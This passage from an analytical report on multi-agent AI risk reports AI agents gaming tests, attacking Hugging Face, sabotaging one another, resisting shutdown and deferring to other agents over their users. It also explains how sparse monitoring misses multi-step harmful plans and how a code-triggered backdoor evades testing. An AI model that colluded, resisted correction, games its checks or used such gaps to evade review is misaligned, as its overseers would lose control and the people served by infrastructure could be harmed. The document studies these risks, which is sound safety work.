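OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier message boards, how training had produced the behaviour, and a break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators spent six days at the company, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German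 wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports an objection from the AI researcher David Krueger that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate.

The data had problems too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Most were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR can't rule out that it lied.

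The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable because it came from a simple text search. The count of agents that joined the attack, and all the findings about their motives, depended on the model's judgement.

### Earlier boards and a German wiki

Agents had used such boards before July. In May an agent was missing a file it needed and left a note asking whether any other agent had it, according to the blogger Simon Willison. More agents found the notes and began to reply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led OpenAI's staff to such a board on 27 June, but they let the test continue. On 6 July OpenAI erased the messages during a repair. It restarted its tests the next day, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours.

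Other agents communicated on the open internet, leaving about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). About 13,000 edits came in the week from 16 June, according to Willison's timeline. The agents traded answers and advice on cheating, and kept the board going after a moderator began to delete pages. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up.

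Outside researchers discovered the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the press reported it. According to Ars Technica, the agents were probably taking a hacking test. But one page title quoted in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* refers to construction wages, so some agents may have had ordinary tasks.

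Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's have done this. The UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories during cybersecurity tests, according to Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

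### Anthropic's experiments

OpenAI's agents mostly had the same goal, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of agents with incompatible goals. Three copies of one Claude model worked on the same program, each instructed to translate it into a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

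Every tested model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted malicious code. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

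The 98% figure overstates how well the episodes went, because in some of them one agent had already won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce between agents also doesn't mean that their users get what they asked for. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, though no user had agreed to one. In one of these, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

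Groups also failed without any conflict. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. When groups chose wrongly, agents either didn't share what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

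In another test, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. Each kept resubmitting its requests to get ahead. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Communication did not make agents much more capable in these tests. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in a set of programs, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable after accounting for these differences. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so communication may have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they searched.

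### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and connected them through the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

Most of the failures began with a person deceiving one agent, but several spread to other agents. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a set of written rules that the researcher could secretly edit. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down when the rules required it. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. Ash at first refused about half of the researcher's requests to follow the rules, but gave in each time after the researcher reworded the request.

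In another case, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They exchanged messages for about an hour, designed a protocol for working together, and then stopped on their own.

Contact between agents could also make them safer. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had sent the same suspicious request to another agent, Mira, and warned her. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. On another occasion, both agents rejected a message from an impostor and congratulated each other. Each had checked the message through the account that the impostor claimed was stolen, so their agreement added no evidence that the claim was false.

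The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often they do. Its setup also did not follow the security advice for the software the agents ran on, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

### A shared aim, or the same incentive many times over?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on nearly identical models, many had impossible tasks, and one general way of cheating would have helped them all. These facts explain most of what the agents did more simply than the idea that they were a single organisation with a goal of its own.

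The way their habits arose supports this. The founder of the main board didn't know that other agents had opened a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes. Anthropic saw the same tendency in a programming experiment, where 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their version of the code. If similar agents in similar situations tend to have the same idea, their behavior can look coordinated even without a plan.

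METR also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and sorted the reasons they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could give several. The most common reasons, and two that concern other agents, were:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
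| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check it, but self-interest leads by a wide margin.

Self-interest alone can't explain the volunteers, though. Many of them thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up, but they also had nothing to gain. Even a slight concern for others would have been enough to make them volunteer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task and can give that up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the others gain three passes and the agent loses 0.05 of one. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than one-sixtieth of its own (0.05 ÷ 3), and this threshold falls as the group grows.

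That concern may come from training. Companies train agents to assist a coordinating agent, and according to Anderson, OpenAI believes this is an important reason its agents deferred to one another so readily. Persistence probably mattered too. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Nobody outside the company has tested either explanation, and METR had no access to the research model that most of the agents ran on.

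Anderson draws four lessons from the incidents:

- A group can be unsafe even if each member is safe, because members can supply one another with skills and excuses.
- Copies of a model may all start to misbehave in the same situation, even if none has a lasting hidden goal.
- Groups that escape control will tend to have ambitious goals.
- Training agents to cooperate may encourage collusion, while training them to resist one another may encourage conflict.

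The July incident supports the second lesson well. It also fits the first, but most of the agents that found the board were already misbehaving, so it is hard to say how much worse the group made their behavior.

The third lesson rests mainly on argument. An agent with a large goal is more likely to need help and so to look for other agents, and if people keep shutting groups down, the most persistent groups will remain. Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed. As far as METR could see, the agents kept to the modest aim of passing a test, and their first main coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when the attack revealed nothing useful. But the investigation did not cover what agents did in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

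Anthropic has some evidence for the fourth lesson. After the company trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated contest. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### What carries over to infrastructure

A utility's agents would work under very different conditions from those in OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring and weakened its models' refusals for the tests, and some agents had enough budget to run for days. An agent that can use only a short list of approved tools, like the one Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid, would have far fewer ways to join an attack. The 90% figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how often agents in a control room would misbehave.

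However, the impossible tasks and incompatible instructions that started the trouble could easily occur on a grid. Impossible tasks are common in infrastructure. An operator might tell an agent to restore a line by six o'clock without knowing that a transformer has burned out. Incompatible instructions are also likely, because the agents of households, aggregators and network operators answer to different owners. A utility could refuse to grant the wide powers that Anthropic's agents had over one another's accounts, but agents could still undo one another's settings on shared equipment.

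The agents' readiness to make sacrifices for other agents would matter more outside a test. An OpenAI agent that gave up its task lost only a score. If an agent running a pumping station lowered the pressure to help agents elsewhere, the station's customers could lose their water.

The most practical worry may be that groups fail to use what only one member knows, because this can happen without bad intentions or unusual abilities. Suppose four agents advise on whether to switch a power line back on. All four have the test results, which look fine, but only one has a repair crew's note about a cracked insulator. Going by Anthropic's results, groups running on most of the models it tested would get this kind of decision wrong more often than right. A utility could avoid the problem by giving every agent the note, or by having a single agent with all the information make the recommendation.

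## How could people lose control of systems run by many agents?

The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company locked the agents out, so people still had a clear way to regain control. They could lose it by three routes:

- Agents deliberately resist correction.
- Operators keep the formal authority to correct agents, but can't use it in time or don't understand enough to use it well.
- Society comes to depend on agents so heavily that nobody can afford to switch them off.

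Only the first route needs agents that act against people's wishes. In the other two, every agent could be doing what its owner asked.

### Agents that resist correction

An agent could resist being switched off without any hostility towards people. Suppose a water company instructs an agent to keep a district's pumps running. The agent can't do that once it is off, so avoiding a shutdown helps it with its task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that staying in operation or gaining resources could help with many tasks, but that whether a system acts on this depends on the system and its constraints.

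Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes more sophisticated kinds of resistance, based on reasoning rather than real cases. An agent might behave well in tests and pursue other aims once it expects nobody to notice. It might hide some of its abilities so that its operator installs safeguards meant for a weaker system. It might also tamper with the check that identifies operators, then reject a real operator's command as an impostor's.

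An agent should sometimes refuse a command, though, such as an operator's order to switch on a power line while a repair crew is working on it. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of case, in which the agent understands the system's aims better than the operator does. To protect the crew, designers have to let the agent refuse dangerous commands, but it might then refuse a safe one by mistake.

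When many agents run a system, people can fail to correct one of them even if no agent resists. Suppose a water company switches off an agent that controls its pumps because it is behaving oddly. A second agent, whose job is to keep all services running, detects that the first has stopped and restarts it. Both agents have followed their instructions, even though the operator sees what looks like resistance.

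Resistance would cause a lasting loss of control only if agents kept running after people had tried to cut off their power and network connections and revoke their login details. The shutdown tests show that some models will try to avoid being stopped, but not that they could succeed against people determined to stop them.

### Operators who can't use their authority

Suppose a utility runs 1,000 agents that each take 20 important actions an hour, and a person needs one minute to check an action. Checking every action would take 20,000 minutes of work each hour, enough for about 333 reviewers. The utility would need 1,400 people working 40 hours a week to keep that many on duty day and night.

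It could instead check a random 1% of actions, which takes between three and four reviewers. But suppose some of the agents carry out a harmful plan that has ten steps. The probability that the reviewers see any of the steps is only

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

| Share of actions checked | Reviewers on duty | Chance of seeing at least one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 9.6% |
| 5% | 16.7 | 40.1% |
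| 20% | 66.7 | 89.3% |
| 100% | 333.3 | 100% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every harmful step they see. Opening a valve may look routine to someone who hasn't seen the other nine steps. If reviewers recognise one in five of the harmful steps they see, checking 1% of actions catches the plan only 2% of the time.

Random checks work much better against behaviour that agents repeat. If agents tried the same ten-step plan 30 times, reviewers who checked 1% of actions would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 300 steps. The utility could therefore use random checks to find common faults, but not to stop a rare one.

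The reviewers may also be too late. At 20 actions an hour, one agent needs half an hour for the ten steps, but ten agents that take one step each could finish in three minutes if the order doesn't matter. Barrett and colleagues point out that people who can't react fast enough have to predict what the system will do, and they may predict a complex AI system's behavior poorly. The utility could make every action wait for approval, but then it would need all 333 reviewers again.

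Even reviewers with enough time may not check properly, because of automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed problems that the aid didn't report, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

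A more reliable agent can make this problem worse. If an agent gives bad advice in one case out of 100, an operator who accepts everything is right in the other 99 and finishes sooner than a colleague who checks. The operator gets little practice at spotting bad advice and has little reason to look for it.

Operators can also lose the skills they would need to take over. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the aid afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. But these doctors were still doing examinations regularly, whereas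 a grid operator might go years without restoring power by hand.

Handing control back to people can itself be dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. They didn't recognise that it had stalled. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

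Those pilots at least knew it was their job to fly the plane. With many agents, it may be unclear which person should take over. Suppose an aggregator's agent stops managing home batteries at 3 a.m. and alerts the aggregator's engineer. The engineer can command the batteries but can't see the state of the grid. The grid operator can see it but has no control over the batteries, so each may wait for the other to act.

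### Looking for gaps in control

Engineers can look for such gaps with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analysing hazards in control systems. Traditional methods work best when an accident starts with a broken part. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works, as it did with the two agents that left the grid 300 megawatts short. The method has four steps:

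1. List the losses to avoid, such as a blackout, and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with the commands that go out and the information that comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities. For example, a grid operator's command to disconnect a group of battery agents could go wrong like this:

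| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it when it is needed | The agents are faulty, but the control room's screen shows them as normal |
| The operator gives it when it isn't needed | After a false alarm, the grid loses batteries that were supporting it |
| The timing is wrong | The operator disconnects the agents after they have already overloaded a line |
| The duration is wrong | The operator reconnects the agents before anyone has repaired the fault |

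Barrett and colleagues compiled AI-related causes for analysts to consider in the fourth step. Some involve mistaken ideas about what the AI can do. An operator may rely on an agent in a situation it can't handle, or may not notice that conditions have changed since its training. Others are organisational. After years without an accident, managers may remove a safeguard because they think it was unnecessary, when in fact they were lucky. Weaknesses like these can build up unnoticed until one event exposes several of them, which is a good reason to audit a system that seems to be working well.

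The researchers tried their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose agents monitor online chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. The study provides a way to search for weak points, but no evidence about how often they cause accidents. It also doesn't cover interactions among agents, or human controllers who use AI to help them. Both omissions matter for a utility with 1,000 agents, which would probably give its reviewers AI assistance.

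Operators may know they should switch an AI system off but refuse because their organisation depends on it. This is one of the listed causes, and it leads to the third route.

### When switching off costs too much

The more it would cost a utility to switch off the agents running its grid, the more harm it will tolerate from them. Suppose switching them off would cost €5 million while the utility still employs people who can run the grid by hand, but €300 million once those people have left, because training replacements takes three years. If a fault in the agents is going to cause €50 million of damage, switching them off makes financial sense only while those people still work there.

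Human skills may start to disappear before agents can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, and firms have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to the whole of society. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has six premises, all of which are open to challenge:

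1. *Large social systems mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.* One could object that these systems already fail many people. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and give human trafficking as an example of an industry that exists because people pay for it. Their argument only requires that things could get much worse.
2. *People keep these systems in line both by steering them and by being needed.* People steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and thought, and about 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. It's hard to know how much this dependence matters, because no society has ever been without it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, which suggests that votes can do a lot even without it.
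3. *If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.* The obvious objection is that people may keep their legal ownership and their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could stay wealthy through investments or government payments and still have less and less say in economic decisions. But shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, and can still replace them. Ownership would lose its force only if owners could no longer understand or overrule the agents.
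4. *Where systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.* However, competition may also reward systems that people can control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put firms at a disadvantage. I think both effects are real. Customers quickly notice a crash or a blackout, but they may never notice that an agent has made their electricity slightly more expensive.
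5. *Problems in one system make the others worse.* A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against limits on AI. But influence can also run the other way, because voters can elect governments that tax those profits or require human staff. New York's regulators, for example, have already started auditing how utilities use AI.
6. *If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to influence events or even meet their basic needs.* The main objection is that adoption may be slow enough for people to notice the drift and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that strong economic growth could hide the problem, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

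The third premise seems the most important to me. As long as people can still overrule agents, they can use their votes and property to correct much of what the later premises describe, but without that ability their legal rights won't help them much. Owners and voters face the same limits of time and understanding as control-room operators, so the third route depends partly on the second.

### What 272 experts expect

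Researchers have no track record from which to calculate how likely any of this is, so they have asked experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

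The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

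The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment, which was outside the top five:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
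| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | outside top five | about 17% | 9% |

Loss of control was not one of the study's 24 risks. Misalignment is the closest match to the first route, and "loss of human agency" is the closest to the third. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines loss of human agency partly as delegating key decisions to AI. Overreliance, which is relevant to both the second and third routes, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

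Multi-agent risk also fell outside the top five for severity. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10% if precautions are taken. But ranking it separately from other risks may understate its importance. One expert said multi-agent systems mainly make other risks worse. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to "just turn it off", which combines the second route with the third.

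The experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. Some considered misalignment implausible with current kinds of AI. Another expert expected that by 2030 AI could reliably do tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to carry out a sustained cyberattack on infrastructure.

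These percentages are best read as what concerned specialists believed in late 2025. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey also predates the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed some answers about multi-agent risk.

The definition of a catastrophe is an even bigger problem for judging loss of control. A severe hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in losses, and the region can still recover. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe from AI without expecting people to lose control permanently.

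### Why would correction fail?

In an analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki break each path to a permanent disaster into steps and ask for a separate argument for every step, including why people could not intervene or recover. They give no probabilities. For gradual disempowerment, one would have to show that people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful influence as a result, and have no realistic way of getting it back. Showing delegation alone is not enough, because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

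Some broader arguments don't fully meet this test. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough abilities, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction would be enough, so a trigger becomes likely over time. For example, a 1% chance each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century. But a trigger only starts a loss of control, so someone who predicts a permanent one must also explain why nobody could contain it.

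Sienicki and Sienicki also write the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

They treat this as shorthand because there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and they stress that a growing gap doesn't prove that control is already inadequate. The review example shows how the gap can grow even if the agents don't improve. If the utility goes from 1,000 agents to 10,000 and keeps the same three or four reviewers, those reviewers can check only 0.1% of actions. Their chance of seeing any step of the ten-step plan falls from 9.6% to 1%. That is a serious weakness, but the utility might still have other ways to stop the plan.

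By this standard, the second route usually leads to accidents rather than a permanent loss of control. Slow or confused operators may fail to prevent a blackout, but they can still disconnect the agents afterwards. The loss of control becomes permanent only if they can't do this, for example because the agents can keep running elsewhere or because society can't function without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. They expect safety-critical industries to adopt it especially slowly. That would give people time to develop familiar protections, such as audits, limited permissions and fail-safe equipment. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

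Utilities' reluctance to let AI control the grid in real time fits this view. Scientific research fits it less well, because a laboratory can start thousands of agents without replacing any equipment. Even slow adoption can lead to dependence, as utilities found with the internet.

The time gained through slow adoption helps only if organisations use it to preserve their ability to run systems without agents. A utility can test this ability by running a district without agents for a day, while it still employs people who know how.

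## How could dependence on AI agents concentrate power?

Once a utility has lost the people who could run its grid by hand, it has to keep its agents switched on, and anyone who can switch them off has power over it. That could be the company that supplies the agents, or a government that can give the company orders.

Dependence on AI agents can concentrate power in other ways. A leader who gives orders to agents no longer needs staff who might refuse. Whoever runs research agents learns what the agents discover before the public does.

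### A supplier that can withdraw its agents

A supplier's power over an essential service depends mainly on how badly the service runs without agents and how long a replacement takes. Suppose a utility needs 90 days to install and test a rival's agents, and loses €2 million a day without agents. Refusing its supplier's new terms would cost €180 million, so the utility would be better off accepting any smaller demand. If it keeps enough trained staff to cut the loss to €200,000 a day, the supplier can extract at most €18 million. If it instead keeps a tested replacement that can take over in five days, the limit is €10 million.

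A contract or a regulator may prohibit such a demand. Neither helps much if the supplier goes bankrupt or its government orders it to stop supplying the agents.

Only a few companies make the equipment that agents need. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background note from an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives these world market shares:

| Product | Largest suppliers | Share |
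|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | ASML | over 80% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC | over 80% |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia | over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 60% together |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | over 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | over 60% together |

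Newer figures for the cloud are slightly higher. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% in the third quarter of 2025, and the three together at 63% (the individual shares are rounded). By the second quarter of 2026 their combined share was 67%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which uses Synergy's data. These shares cover everything businesses buy from the cloud, including ordinary storage and databases, so they don't show who runs the agents in essential services.

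Nobody seems to have good data on market shares for frontier models. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* says such data are difficult to obtain and counts developers instead. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight of them offered the best quality available at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and a model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months.

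The best objection to the idea that AI suppliers will gain much power is that a customer that dislikes its supplier's terms can often find another model. Falling prices support this objection. Adjusted for quality, model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. cep's *Competition in GenAI*, an assessment by a European think tank, also finds the market for these models more competitive than its researchers had expected, although computing power remains a bottleneck.

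A utility can't replace its agents as easily as an office can replace a chatbot, because it has to test the new ones on its own equipment and set their permissions again. The OECD expects switching to become harder as agents become more deeply integrated into IT systems. A utility that does switch may still depend on the same company, because rival models may run in that company's data centres. Most leading models also come from the United States or China, so a utility elsewhere could change suppliers and still depend on the same government.

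### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

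The government feared that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic says the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, reportedly raised the alarm.

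Some customers regained access sooner than others. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a "set of U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 returned around the end of the month. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

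A European utility that relied on Mythos would have had to wait longer than an American one, whatever the terms of its contract. The European Commission had only recently gained access to the models when Anthropic switched them off. A critic quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) objected that the order took the models from allied governments just when they needed them for cyber defence.

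The case leaves little doubt that a government can cut off a frontier model worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence of how much damage such a cutoff would do, because the shutdown was short and Anthropic's other models kept working.

Suppliers can set terms too, even for a powerful customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and later sought assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. MeriTalk reports that after talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk".

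The courts have split over the designation, which rests on two separate legal grounds. A federal judge in California found one use of it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon was able to walk away, but a small water company that had built its operations around one supplier's agents might have to accept whatever terms that supplier set.

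### Orders that no longer need people to carry them out

Leaders need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants today, and argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If such systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need the consent of the people the AI replaced.

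Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the organisation's report, describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The probability that at least one refuses is

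$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If obedient agents replace 17 of them, the probability falls to

$$1 - 0.9^{3} \approx 0.27$$

One refusal may not stop the order, but it could be enough to alert a court or a newspaper.

A developer could, though, train a model to refuse unlawful orders. Since copies of a model tend to decide alike, all 17 agents might then refuse together, which would make them more dependable than most human workforces. This is a strong objection, but trained refusals restrain a model's users more than its developers, who can weaken them, as OpenAI did for the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Users may also find a way around a refusal, as a researcher did with the agent Ash.

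An agent could also appear to serve its owner while obeying someone else. Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly trains a model to obey anyone who enters a certain code of ten letters and digits. Without the code, the model behaves normally, so it passes every test and a grid company buys it. There are $36^{10}$, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible codes, so a tester making a million guesses per second would need about 116 years to try them all. Auditors would do better to inspect the training data and the model's internal activity, and to restrict who can change a model without a colleague's approval.

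The evidence for this step is still indirect. The owl experiment suggests that a secret loyalty could spread to later models if agents help to train them, but a fondness for owls is much simpler than a loyalty that stays hidden until someone enters a code. The trait rarely passed between unrelated models, which supports Davidson and colleagues' proposal that, as one safeguard, governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

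Suppose a president wants to cut off power to a city where the opposition is strong, the night before an election. Today the order would have to pass through the grid company's managers and the operators on shift, any of whom could refuse, stall or call a journalist. If agents did the switching, one person with the right login might be able to cut the power alone. Most grid agents still only advise, so most control rooms still have this check. Even with agents in charge, repair crews could try to reconnect the city by hand, and the president would need people or machines to stop them.

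Replacing civil servants with AI agents needs no new equipment, because much government work consists of decisions on files, which agents can already read and write. Today, a minister who wanted to stop benefit payments to political opponents would need hundreds of caseworkers to cooperate. Agents could process the same files overnight, and the few remaining officials might see only the total number of payments stopped.

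A laboratory director with thousands of research agents needs fewer scientists, so there are fewer people who can refuse to help build a weapon or warn the public about one. The staff of AI companies matter most, because they are best placed to notice a secret loyalty and stop it from spreading. They also talk to outsiders. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Agents can also raise an alarm, as some did in the DeepMind experiment, but it only helps if a person reads it.

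### What the companies know first

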